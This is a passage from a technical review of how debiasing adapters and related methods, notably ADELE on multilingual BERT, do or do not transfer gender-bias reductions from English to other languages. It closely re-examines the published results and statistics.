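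Lauscher and colleagues report only the overall average. Results for each group of professions would help to show what the adapter changed. If ADELE had weakened stereotypes, the scores for typically female and typically male professions should have moved closer together, whereas all three groups should have changed by about the same amount if it had made mBERT less sensitive to feminine endings.

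The experiment also lacks a control adapter trained on English text without the gender swaps. Long training on any English text might change how mBERT processes German, and a model that is worse at predicting German words can get a lower bias score. A control adapter would show how much of the 39% reduction came from the swaps.

### Six languages on a word-vector test

All the evidence for the other five languages comes from XWEAT. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) created this test in *Are We Consistently Biased?* by machine-translating the English word lists and having native speakers correct them. When an English word has both masculine and feminine translations, such as *Freund* and *Freundin* for "friend", the lists include both to avoid creating a bias.

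The ADELE experiment used the science and art lists, where a positive effect size means male words are closer to science. Lauscher and colleagues averaged each word's vectors in two ways, with and without the input vectors that mBERT looks up before its first layer. In the table, "n.s." marks effects they report as not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Language | With input vectors: mBERT | With input vectors: ADELE | Without input vectors: mBERT | Without input vectors: ADELE |
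|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.42 | 0.20 n.s. | 1.36 | −0.08 |
| German | 0.59 n.s. | −0.04 n.s. | 0.62 n.s. | −0.05 n.s. |
| Spanish | −0.47 n.s. | −0.49 n.s. | −0.55 n.s. | −0.63 n.s. |
| Italian | 1.02 | −0.25 n.s. | −0.55 n.s. | −0.63 n.s. |
| Croatian | −0.57 n.s. | 0.72 n.s. | 1.08 | 0.79 n.s. |
| Russian | 1.49 | 1.24 | 0.62 | −0.05 |
| Turkish | −0.55 n.s. | −0.33 n.s. | −0.61 n.s. | −0.34 n.s. |

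Outside English, the effect moved closer to zero in 8 of the 12 combinations of language and layers. But only 4 of the 12 starting effects were significant: Italian and Russian with the input vectors, and Croatian and Russian without them. In the other 8, the test had not shown any bias to remove.

The best single result was in Italian, where the effect with the input vectors went from a significant 1.02 to a non-significant −0.25. The German effects fell almost to zero with both averages, which agrees with the improvement on BEC-Pro, but neither was significant to begin with.

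With the input vectors, the Russian effect fell by only 17%, from 1.49 to 1.24, and remained significant, while the English effect fell by 86%. Without the input vectors, the reported Russian effect fell from 0.62 to −0.05, but there are reasons to doubt both numbers.

The Croatian results depended on whether the input vectors were included. Without them, the effect fell from 1.08 to 0.79 and was no longer significant. The drop was only 27%, however, and a small change can move a result across the significance threshold. With the input vectors, the effect went from −0.57 to 0.72, so it changed from running against the stereotype to matching it and grew slightly in size. Neither of these two values was significant.

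Turkish effects shrank by about 40% with both averages. Before debiasing, they were insignificant and opposite to the stereotype, with female words closer to science.

Spanish did not improve. Its effects also ran against the stereotype at the start, and they moved slightly further from zero, from −0.47 to −0.49 and from −0.55 to −0.63. The adapter's influence may still have reached Spanish. In English, the adapter lowered the score, weakening the link between men and science, but lowering a score that is already negative increases the measured bias. The score fell in 9 of the 12 combinations, as it did in English, although some of these changes were tiny. An adapter's influence can therefore carry over to another language without reducing the measured bias there.

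It is also surprising that mBERT shows no stereotype in Spanish on this test. When Lauscher and Glavaš tested older word embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia, Spanish had the largest effect of the seven languages:

| Language | Wikipedia word embeddings |
|---|---|
| English | 1.30 |
| German | 0.46 n.s. |
| Spanish | 1.47 |
| Italian | 1.00 |
| Croatian | 0.72 n.s. |
| Russian | 0.59 n.s. |
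| Turkish | −0.88 |

The effect sizes are not strictly comparable with those for mBERT, because the two studies calculated the effect from different sides of the word lists, but the signs have the same meaning. mBERT also learned Spanish from Wikipedia. Either it did not learn the association between men and science, or testing it on single words without a sentence does not reveal the association. If the second explanation is correct, the Spanish scores are little help in judging whether ADELE worked.

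### Probable errors in the published numbers

Without the input vectors, Spanish and Italian have identical effects both before debiasing (−0.55) and after (−0.63). German and Russian also match, with 0.62 before and −0.05 after. Two pairs of languages are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places in both rows by chance, so someone probably copied numbers into the wrong columns.

The Italian and Russian results are more likely to be wrong than the Spanish and German ones. The Spanish and German effects hardly depend on whether the average includes the input vectors, but without them the Italian effect drops from 1.02 to −0.55 and the Russian one from 1.49 to 0.62. If the Italian numbers are wrong, Italian is no longer an example of a language whose bias changes direction with the choice of layers, though Croatian still is.

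The significance marks are also inconsistent. Lauscher and colleagues mark the German effects of 0.62 and −0.05 as insignificant but leave identical Russian effects unmarked. They also leave the English effect of −0.08 unmarked, although they mark the larger effect of 0.20 as insignificant.

A rough calculation shows which marks are plausible. With $n$ words in each gendered list, the effect sizes from the permutation test's random reshuffles have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, so an effect is significant at the 5% level, in a one-sided test, if its size is above

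$$1.645 \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

The original English lists have eight words each, which gives a significance threshold of 0.82. This agrees with all the other marks in the table, where the smallest significant effect is 1.02 and the largest insignificant one is 0.79. An effect of 0.62 would be significant only with at least 15 words in each list, and an effect of 0.05 only with more than 2,000. The effects of −0.05 and −0.08 therefore can't be significant, so either the marks are missing or the numbers are wrong.

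Without the doubtful Italian and Russian results, ten combinations remain, and the effect shrank in seven of them. Three had a significant effect initially, which fell by 75% in Italian, 27% in Croatian and 17% in Russian. This is still some evidence of transfer, but only one of those three reductions was large.

All these numbers come from the preprint that Lauscher and colleagues posted on 8 September 2021, which has no later revision. The paper appeared that November in the conference publication Findings of EMNLP. It is worth comparing the XWEAT results with the conference version before reusing them. The conference version's web page also offers the software, which may be enough to rerun the test.

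### The claim of transfer to six languages

In the body of the paper, Lauscher and colleagues call the XWEAT results "somewhat mixed, but overall encouraging", which is more accurate than the abstract. They also plotted the effects for every range of layers and concluded that bias fell in all languages, but the Spanish numbers in their table do not support this. Later readers have tended to repeat the stronger claim. Reusens and colleagues, for example, cite ADELE as a method that can transfer debiasing across six languages.

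Vashishtha and colleagues object that ADELE's tests measure bias in word representations, and that training only on English misses the cultural context of other languages. The first objection applies to all the languages except German, where BEC-Pro uses the model's predictions in sentences. People use encoders to process sentences, and an encoder's vector for a lone word may not reflect how it treats that word in context. Vashishtha and colleagues fully fine-tuned multilingual encoders on English text, tested them with sentences in Indian languages, and found only limited transfer.

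Lauscher and colleagues did not train mBERT with ADELE for any task. Jain and colleagues criticise the experiment for this, and for covering mostly languages with plenty of data. Without task results, nobody can tell whether mBERT still worked properly in Croatian or Turkish with the adapters in place.

The experiment did not include an mBERT model debiased by full fine-tuning either, so it can't show whether adapters transfer better or worse than updating all the weights. Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2026, but they trained on gender-swapped text in five languages, including all four that they tested, so theirs is not a test of zero-shot transfer. They also combined both approaches with SelfDebias, the method that adjusts a model's predictions without training. Their scores show the distance from a neutral 50 on the gender items of a translated CrowS-Pairs, averaged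 over German, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese:

| Model | No debiasing | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 4.71 | 2.66 | 3.85 |
| XLM-R | 6.96 | 2.49 | 2.02 |

Full fine-tuning did better than adapters in mBERT, but adapters did slightly better in XLM-R. In German, mBERT's score worsened from 8.48 to 11.88 with adapters and improved to 5.06 with full fine-tuning. These differences come from a single random seed and small tests. Most of the Chinese scores are multiples of 0.83, which suggests that test had only 120 pairs. Random answers to 120 pairs would give a score 3.6 points from 50 on average, so the results do not show that either approach is better.

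### Later adapters on mBERT and XLM-R

There appears to be no direct replication of ADELE's experiment in the same six languages. The closest later study is by Jain and colleagues, who also trained their adapters on English text. Of their seven other languages, only Italian had been in the ADELE experiment. The table gives the useful fairness of each model with and without their four combined debiasing adapters. This score combines accuracy with even treatment of groups, and higher is better:

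| Language | mBERT | mBERT, debiased | XLM-R | XLM-R, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| French | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Hindi | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Tamil | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Marathi | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Swahili | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Gujarati | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

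Italian's score in mBERT did not change, though Jain and colleagues count it among the improvements. The Swahili score fell by almost half. Bad translations can't easily explain that fall, since both versions of mBERT were scored on the same test. Native speakers checked samples of the translations and judged 86% correct in Swahili, compared with 80% in Gujarati, where the score rose. Jain and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining may explain why the Swahili score got worse in mBERT but better in XLM-R.

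The large gains for XLM-R are not evidence of less gender bias. In English, undebiased XLM-R could barely do the task, with a correlation of 0.20 with human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.72 with the debiasing adapters, but the average difference in ratings between gender identities also rose, from 0.11 to 0.46. Calculating useful fairness for gender alone gives

$$0.20 \cdot (1 - 0.11) = 0.18 \quad \text{before}, \qquad 0.72 \cdot (1 - 0.46) = 0.39 \quad \text{after}.$$

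The score more than doubled while the gender gap became four times as large. For the other seven languages, Jain and colleagues report only the score averaged over gender, race and religion, so the same thing could have happened in those languages.

XLM-R's gender adapter barely reduced bias even in English, so there was little debiasing to carry over to other languages. By itself, the adapter left the CrowS-Pairs score at 56.10 and changed the StereoSet score, which was already close to neutral, only from 50.36 to 50.27. The language score fell from 77.68 to 70.36. ADELE also barely changed RoBERTa's CrowS-Pairs score in Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's experiment.

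The English results for mBERT are better. With all four adapters, the gender difference fell from 0.12 to 0.09, while the correlation with human ratings dropped only from 0.80 to 0.78. But combining only the race and profession adapters also gave a gender difference of 0.09, so the improvement may not come from the gender adapter.

The result most relevant to ADELE comes from Jain and colleagues' test of the gender adapter alone, frozen beneath a task adapter. The gender difference in mBERT fell from 0.12 to 0.06, but the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.80 to 0.25. The correlation fell much less in English BERT. ADELE's adapter may do less harm, but this result shows that an adapter can halve the measured bias in mBERT and leave the model nearly useless for a task, even in the language the adapter was trained on.

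*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) describes later experiments with larger, text-generating models, which were fine-tuned on English and tested for stereotypes in other languages. It advises caution about relying on such transfer and recommends checking how debiasing in English affects a model's performance in each language where people will use it.

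## How multilingual BERT represents gender

ADELE's English-trained adapters reduced measured bias in German but had mixed effects in five other languages. The way mBERT's vectors encode gender may explain this difference. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* that the strongest gender signals are similar in English, French and Spanish, while many weaker ones differ between languages. A correction learned in English could therefore affect another language but leave much of its gender information in place. No one appears to have tested this explanation on a debiasing adapter, so applying it to ADELE is inference.

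### Predicting gender across languages

An adapter applies the same weights to every language, so its effect on French depends on whether gender changes French and English vectors in the same way. The difference between two vectors has a direction, which is the pattern of increases and decreases across their 768 numbers. If "elle" differs from "il" in the same direction as "she" differs from "he", an adapter that responds to the English difference will also respond to the French one.

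Gonen and colleagues tested this with 255,682 English, 42,773 French and 46,931 Spanish biographies, which were not translations of one another. They averaged mBERT's final-layer vectors over each biography and trained a linear classifier to predict the person's gender. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a single direction. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

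| Biographies tested | Always guessing "male" | Trained on English | Trained on French | Trained on Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.71 | 99.27 | 98.10 | 97.29 |
| French | 71.49 | 95.97 | 97.50 | 94.61 |
| Spanish | 72.58 | 84.04 | 84.10 | 85.97 |

Using a classifier trained on another language lowered accuracy by less than three points. The Spanish scores look weaker, partly because always guessing "male" already gives 72.58%. Training on Spanish improves on that baseline by 13.4 points and training on English by 11.5, so most of the gain carries over.

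These scores probably depend heavily on pronouns. The biographies are in the third person, and the gender labels come from names and pronouns, so a classifier can do well by detecting "she" or "elle". The experiment shows that mBERT represents a person's stated gender similarly in the three languages, but it doesn't test whether mBERT associates nursing with women in each.

### Iterative nullspace projection

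Gonen and colleagues then asked whether erasing gender from one language would erase it from another. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had introduced to remove chosen information from vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender, and scale its weights to give a direction $w$ of length 1.
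2. Remove every vector's component along that direction:

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w.$$

3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors. It has to find another direction, at right angles to the first.
4. Remove that direction too, and continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors for which the classifier's weighted sum is zero. Step 2 moves each vector to the nearest point in that set.

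In a two-dimensional example, each biography is a dot, with men towards the upper right and women towards the lower left. The classifier draws a straight line between the two groups, and $w$ is an arrow at right angles to that line. The projection moves each dot along the arrow's direction until it reaches the line through the origin that is parallel to the classifier's line. If $w = (0.8, 0.6)$, a man at $(3, 1)$ and a woman at $(-1, -2)$ have weighted sums of 3 and −2, and both dots land on $(0.6, -0.8)$. The projection removes the difference between them but keeps each dot's position along the line, which might encode something else, such as profession.

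Removing one direction from mBERT's 768-dimensional representations leaves 767 dimensions, and the genders may still differ in some of them. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that learning the directions from data removes more gender information than picking them by hand. After they removed ten learned directions from a set of word embeddings, a linear classifier could identify a word's gender leaning with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after they removed ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "she" and "he".

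INLP protects only against linear classifiers. After 35 rounds on the same embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

### Erasing gender from one language at a time

Gonen and colleagues ran 100 rounds of INLP separately for each language. They then tried to predict gender in all three languages after removing each set of directions. Accuracy is again in per cent:

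| Biographies tested | Before removal | English directions removed | French directions removed | Spanish directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| French | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
| Spanish | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 |

Within a language, accuracy fell to the level of always guessing "male". Across languages, it fell by about three points at most.

Removing a language's gender directions also affected profession prediction mostly in that language. Removing the Spanish directions lowered profession accuracy in Spanish from 57.8% to 51.8%, but removing another language's directions never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Gonen and colleagues attribute the losses within a language to the correlation between gender and profession.

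### Shared and language-specific directions

Their explanation for the two results is that predicting gender takes only one good direction, whereas erasing it means removing every direction that a classifier could use. To check this, they compared the 100 English directions with the 100 French ones. The first English direction had a cosine of 0.777 with the first French one, the second pair had 0.597, and the third had 0.453. These were the three highest values among all 10,000 pairs. The average size of the cosine was 0.037. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average of about

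$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \cdot 768}} \approx 0.029,$$

so most of the English and French directions are hardly more alike than chance.

A second analysis by Gonen and colleagues confirmed that the English and French gender directions only partly overlap. They kept only the part of the English vectors that lay along English gender directions, then removed the French gender directions from it. This would have removed all the variation if the two languages used the same directions, and about as much as removing 100 random directions (13% on average) if they had no special overlap. The actual loss was larger than in the random control but far from complete. Comparisons with Spanish gave the same pattern.

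Even the closest pair of directions doesn't match fully. Suppose that English representations of men and women differ by 1 along some direction, and that the matching French direction has a cosine of $c$ with it. If $c = 0.777$, a French classifier detects a difference of $c \approx 0.78$, and removing the French direction leaves a difference of $\sqrt{1 - c^2} \approx 0.63$. A single imperfect match can therefore be good enough to predict gender but too poor to remove it. The real experiment removed 100 directions, so this can be only part of the explanation.

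Differences in grammatical gender can't be the whole reason removal failed. French and Spanish mark gender on adjectives and articles and English doesn't, but removal also failed between French and Spanish, which have similar gender systems.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection protected word embeddings against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. A hundred INLP directions therefore don't mean that mBERT encodes gender in a hundred separate ways. Many of the weaker directions may be by-products of repeatedly fitting classifiers.

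A similar structure can lead to a different result in another task. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes shared and language-specific components in the multilingual model Aya-23. When researchers tried to remove particular facts from the model, forgetting did transfer between languages, which the paper attributes to the dominance of the shared components. Its evidence for the overlap between languages is a two-dimensional plot, which is weaker evidence than the cosines for mBERT.

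### How far this applies to adapters

ADELE is meant to rebalance associations rather than erase gender, so 97.6% accuracy in predicting gender on English after removing the French directions wouldn't count against a debiasing method. If stereotypes lie mainly along the strong shared directions, an English-trained adapter could weaken those stereotypes in French without affecting the French-specific directions. This is a guess, because the classifiers predicted people's gender and did not measure stereotypes.

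Adapters are also non-linear, whereas INLP applies one fixed projection to every vector. An adapter could therefore change the vector for "nurse" in an English sentence but have little effect on its French equivalent, even if both had the same gender component, because the vectors differ in other ways. It might also respond to gender information that a linear classifier can't detect. The similarity of linear gender directions between languages is thus only a rough guide to what an adapter will do.

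Gonen and colleagues altered averaged vectors from the final layer, after mBERT had finished processing the text, while ADELE changes the vectors in all 12 layers. The languages may share more or less of their gender representation in the middle layers than in the final one.

Research on adapters built for a different purpose gives one reason to expect some transfer. In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) trained adapters to make an English model work in German, French, Hebrew or Arabic, and ran some tests on mBERT. They asked whether the adapters used a separate set of features that the frozen model had left free. Switching off the features that the adapters had changed most harmed the predictions, but so did switching off random features, which suggests that the adapters' effects were not confined to a separate set. The vectors also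 kept much of their original structure. The main directions separating parts of speech in the English model had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with those in the German and French versions.

If debiasing adapters also build on the existing structure, a correction made in English could carry over to other languages through the gender directions they share. One could test this directly by passing translated sentences through mBERT with and without ADELE and measuring how much of the change in each language lies along those shared directions.

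### An English gender direction tested in Chinese

Two years before the INLP experiments, Liang, Dufter and Schütze tested DensRay, a method closer to an adapter that acts in every layer (*Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, 2020). They collected sentences containing 23 masculine and 23 feminine English words, mostly for family members. For each layer, DensRay uses these sentences to calculate the direction that best separates words of different genders while keeping words of the same gender close together. It then sets every token's component along that direction to zero before the next layer. They judged the method by mBERT's word predictions.

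They tested mBERT on sentences such as "___ is a professor", using 320 occupations in English and 302 in Chinese. The gap in the table is the average absolute difference between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she", so 0 means no bias:

| Language | Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, before | 0.51 | 0.14 | 1.66 |
| English, after | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1.33 |
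| Chinese, before | 0.24 | 0.07 | 1.39 |
| Chinese, after | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

DensRay reduced the gap in mBERT by 20% in English and 12% in Chinese, so more than half of the relative effect carried over to Chinese. The same method had cut the gap in English BERT by 82%, from 1.98 to 0.36. Because its effect on mBERT was small even in English, the change of language was not the main reason DensRay worked poorly on mBERT.

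Debiasing also lowered the combined probability that mBERT assigned to "he" and "she", from 0.65 to 0.46 in English and from 0.31 to 0.17 in Chinese. When a competing method caused a similar drop in English BERT, the researchers took it as a sign that the method had damaged the language model. These results don't fully support their conclusion that English data can "effectively debias Chinese".

It is useful to distinguish bias in the underlying model from the way it appears in a language. Chinese nouns don't mark gender and most German nouns for people do, but models of both languages can link professions to gender. Some researchers argue that removing the underlying bias is largely independent of language. The later INLP results count against a strong version of this view, because removing gender from one language left most of it recoverable in the others.

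### Bias that spreads from English

Transfer between languages can also increase bias. Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, created the French and Spanish biography collections that Gonen and colleagues later used, along with a German one. They trained classifiers to predict occupations from mBERT's vectors, after deleting names and pronouns. Some classifiers learned only from the target language, while others learned from English first. The table gives the average gap in accuracy between women and men, in percentage points:

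| Target language | Trained in that language | Transferred from English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.16 | 5.48 |
| German | 4.89 | 7.51 |
| French | 8.75 | 8.97 |

The gap grew in all three languages, though only slightly in French. This is consistent with classifiers carrying over associations from the English biographies, but the training sets also differed in size and share of women. Zhao and colleagues balanced the genders within each occupation in some experiments on word embeddings, but they report no such test for mBERT.

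Their word embeddings provide a cleaner example of debiasing that spreads. Researchers usually train these embeddings separately for each language and then map one language into another's space. Zhao and colleagues mapped three languages into ordinary English embeddings and into debiased ones. Their bias score compares how close masculine job titles are to male words with how close feminine titles are to female words, and 0 is ideal:

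| Language | Before mapping | Mapped to ordinary English | Mapped to debiased English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.0803 | 0.0889 | 0.0665 |
| German | 0.1079 | 0.1124 | 0.0876 |
| French | 0.0940 | 0.1027 | 0.0905 |

Debiased English lowered the score by 25% for Spanish, 22% for German and 12% for French, compared with ordinary English. mBERT has no separate mapping step, so this result is only an analogy for what might happen inside it.

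### Combining several source languages

If each language has its own mixture of gender directions, several source languages together might capture those of a new language better than English alone. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMSAE, a method based on this idea. IMSAE extends SAL, a single-language method that removes the direction most strongly correlated with a protected attribute. With two genders, this direction runs from the average vector for women to the average vector for men.

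IMSAE repeats the calculation for different groups of languages and removes a direction each time. With English and German as sources, the groups are English alone, German alone, and both together. Shao and colleagues assume that every language's vectors combine a few shared patterns. Different groups weight these patterns differently, and one of the resulting directions may be close to the one for a language with no data.

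They tested mBERT on the multilingual biographies, measuring the gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their occupation. Lower is better:

| Data used for removal | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| Target language only | 13.5 | 27.3 | 19.4 |
| One other language (average) | 15.8 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| Several other languages (IMSAE) | 15.6 | 25.7 | 22.2 |
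| All languages, including the target (IMSAE) | 13.6 | 25.4 | 19.6 |

Without data in the target language, IMSAE did no better than the average result from a single other language. Shao and colleagues report an advantage for IMSAE in the larger models Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but not in mBERT. In French, using French data reduced the gap by 3.4 points, while IMSAE without French reduced it by 0.6. German is the exception, since German data barely helped, while the English direction alone lowered the gap to 23.1. The German collection is by far the smallest, so this could be chance.

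Results on a second task, hate-speech detection, were also mixed. For languages that IMSAE hadn't used, mBERT's gender gap shrank in English (from 4.4 to 0.1) and Portuguese (12.0 to 6.8) but grew in Spanish (3.6 to 5.9), Italian (2.1 to 3.1) and Polish (11.6 to 12.0). Shao and colleagues say grammatical gender hinders transfer, but Portuguese has it too and improved the most. That result may be unreliable, because the Portuguese data had only about 800 training examples.

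### Separating grammatical from social gender

Debiasing Spanish should weaken the link between engineers and men without making the model worse at gender agreement between nouns, articles and adjectives. An adapter can learn almost nothing about this agreement from English text. In 2026, Xiao and Li removed a direction for grammatical gender from mBERT and found that most of the difference between masculine and feminine job titles remained. This suggests that a method could treat grammatical gender and social gender separately, at least in part.

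The result doesn't show that such a method would reduce stereotypes, because the remaining difference between *actor* and *actriz* includes the legitimate distinction between a man and a woman. Xiao and Li also describe their measurement inconsistently. In one passage, they measure the difference along the direction they had just removed, where it would always be zero. In another, they refer to a separate direction for social gender, which is presumably what they used.

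Xiao and Li estimated the grammatical direction in several ways. The simplest, subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one, removed 93% of the gap between inanimate nouns on average across models and settings. The direction from a support vector machine, the kind of classifier Gonen and colleagues used for INLP, removed 77%. This is another reason not to treat each direction a classifier finds as a distinct gender feature. Xiao and Li used only final-layer vectors and estimated the direction separately for Spanish and French, so their results don't show whether it transfers.

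In *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Schröter and Basirat (2025) trained classifiers on each layer of mBERT to predict the grammatical gender of nouns in Arabic, Beja, Danish, German, Greek, Italian and Russian. They measured transfer by calculating how much a classifier trained on one language reduced uncertainty about gender in another. Transfer worked best between languages with similar gender categories, and language family mattered less. Information related to a noun's meaning transferred better than information about its form, and gender was easier to predict from the higher layers.

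By extension, an adapter trained on English might affect gender as part of a word's meaning, such as whether a noun refers to a woman, more than gendered endings such as the German *-in*. But the experiment's seven languages did not include English, and it involved no debiasing.

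## Choosing the languages to train on

ADELE's adapters were trained only on English text. Someone who wants to reduce bias in Hindi or German could also train on text in that language, or on a mixture of languages. Most researchers who have compared these options in mBERT and XLM-R updated all of the model's weights, so their results are direct evidence about the choice of text but only indirect evidence about adapters. The main exception is the 2026 study by Liang and colleagues, who trained adapters on text in five languages.

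### Translating gender-swapped sentences

Plain word swaps produce bad grammar in many languages, so Vashishtha and colleagues swapped the words in English first and translated the results:

1. They collected words connected with India, such as the names of foods, places and religions, from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge.
2. They picked 20,000 English Wikipedia sentences containing these words.
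3. They swapped the gendered words, using ADELE's 193 pairs plus pairs of Indian first names. Each male name went with a female name of similar spelling.
4. They machine-translated the text into Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi.

A good translation program handles gender agreement, so a Hindi verb takes its feminine form when the English subject is a woman. But Bengali uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" can become identical sentences, and the model then learns nothing about gender from the pair. Vashishtha and colleagues also warn of translation errors and unnatural phrasing, especially in languages with less data.

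They fine-tuned all the weights of the cased version of mBERT and of XLM-R, then tested both models with DisCo, on which 0 means no bias. The Indian figures are averages over the six languages:

| Training text | mBERT: English | mBERT: Indian languages | XLM-R: English | XLM-R: Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| English | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Target language | – | 0.80 | – | 0.85 |
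| Target language and English | – | 0.78 | – | 0.78 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| All six and English | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

English-only training worked well in English for both models. In mBERT, the benefit did not transfer to the six Indian languages. Their average bias score rose slightly, and only Gujarati improved. In XLM-R, the Indian average fell by 4%, compared with 22% for the English score. Vashishtha and colleagues describe the mBERT results as similar to XLM-R's, which overlooks this difference.

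Adding text in the target language lowered XLM-R's bias score in all six languages, and the average fell from 0.89 to 0.78. In mBERT, the same mixture lowered the average by only 0.03, and the scores for Tamil and Marathi got worse. XLM-R had more measured bias to begin with, which may partly explain why it improved more.

The training runs also differed in length. English-only training took 50,000 updates of 32 sentences each, while the other runs made a single pass through their data. For one Indian language, a pass through 20,000 sentences and their swapped copies would take about 1,250 updates. Training on the target language therefore worked about as well as training on English with roughly a fortieth as many updates, and a longer run might have worked better. The short runs may also explain why mBERT's English score stayed at 0.88 when English was one of seven languages in the mixture.

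Small differences in the table could be noise, since each entry comes from a single score per language. DisCo counts only statistically significant differences, which are easier to find with Hindi's 164 pairs of names than with Tamil's 19. A higher score in Hindi therefore doesn't prove that the model is more biased in Hindi than in Tamil.

Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, found a similar pattern in XLM-R with a different test. They fine-tuned all the weights on English Wikipedia text with swapped terms for gender, race and religion. Their test consisted of 1,042 CrowS-Pairs items, machine-translated into four languages, and their score measures how far apart the model rates the two sentences of a pair, whichever one it prefers. The table shows the percentage reduction in this score, averaged over all kinds of bias:

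| Language | CDA | More dropout | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7 | 9.6 | 22.4 |
| Russian | 6.3 | 5.0 | 23.9 |
| Chinese | 5.3 | 2.7 | 38.0 |
| Indonesian | 5.1 | 5.1 | 22.9 |
| Thai | 3.9 | 4.6 | 34.3 |

CDA's effect in the other languages was 30% to 50% of its effect in English. However, the dropout model, which trained on English Wikipedia without any swapped words, did about as well as CDA in Indonesian and slightly better in Thai. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from extra training rather than from the gender swaps, and the same may be true of ADELE's transfer results.

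SentenceDebias subtracts a bias direction, computed from English sentences, instead of training the model. It was the only one of the three methods that worked at least as well in the other languages as in English.

### Training in one language and testing in another

Reusens and colleagues compared English, French, German and Dutch as training languages for uncased mBERT, the version used in ADELE. They debiased the model in each language and tested it in all four, which gives 16 combinations for each method. For CDA and dropout, they updated all the weights, using 10% of the training language's Wikipedia. SentenceDebias and two other projection methods changed only the final-layer vectors.

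The main figures are distances from a neutral score of 50 on CrowS-Pairs, averaged over gender, race and religion. After CDA in English, the distance for English rose from 6.11 to 13.43. Across all 16 combinations of training and test language, CDA made almost no difference, while SentenceDebias reduced the distance by 13%. When the four combinations that use the same language for training and testing are excluded, SentenceDebias reduced the distance by 15% and CDA still did not reduce it.

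Most of the rise to 13.43 in English came from the religion score, which went from 60.00 to 75.28, and the rest came from race. The gender score went from 49.17 to 50.83, so it stayed equally close to neutral. Reusens and colleagues explain the rise as overcorrection, but the religion score was already on the stereotyped side of 50 and moved further from it.

The gender scores for CDA give a better idea of what might happen with ADELE. They show how often mBERT preferred the more stereotyped sentence:

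| Tested in | No debiasing | English text | French text | German text | Dutch text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.17 | 50.83 | 49.72 | 45.28 | 45.56 |
| French | 50.83 | 59.72 | 52.22 | 53.89 | 55.83 |
| German | 60.90 | 53.29 | 55.24 | 54.46 | 53.04 |
| Dutch | 56.32 | 56.62 | 54.32 | 56.30 | 52.97 |

Training on English text brought the German score much closer to 50, which agrees with ADELE's improvement on German BEC-Pro. It had no effect on Dutch and made French worse. German was also the most biased language before debiasing. English and French were almost neutral, so debiasing could hardly improve them and could easily make them worse.

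Some of the other methods did overcorrect. For example, iterative nullspace projection with German text took the German gender score from 60.90 to 47.69. Reusens and colleagues found that training and testing in the same language often overcorrected, so the best training language was usually different from the test language. CDA for gender is partly an exception, since French text was best for French and Dutch text for Dutch.

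SentenceDebias with English text gave gender scores of 49.17 in English, 50.00 in French, 51.71 in German and 49.59 in Dutch. These scores show very good transfer, but a model that no longer distinguishes gendered words would also score close to 50. Reusens and colleagues did not test whether mBERT could still use gender where a sentence requires it.

#### The advantage of Dutch

CDA and dropout worked best with Dutch text. The table averages the published distances from 50 over the four test languages and the three kinds of bias:

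| Training text | CDA | More dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| English | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| French | 11.0 | 9.7 |
| German | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Dutch | 9.4 | 9.1 |

Reusens and colleagues point out that mBERT saw less Dutch in pretraining than any of the other three languages. They suggest that further training lets the model learn unbiased associations while it becomes more familiar with the language. They therefore recommend training on the language with the least pretraining data.

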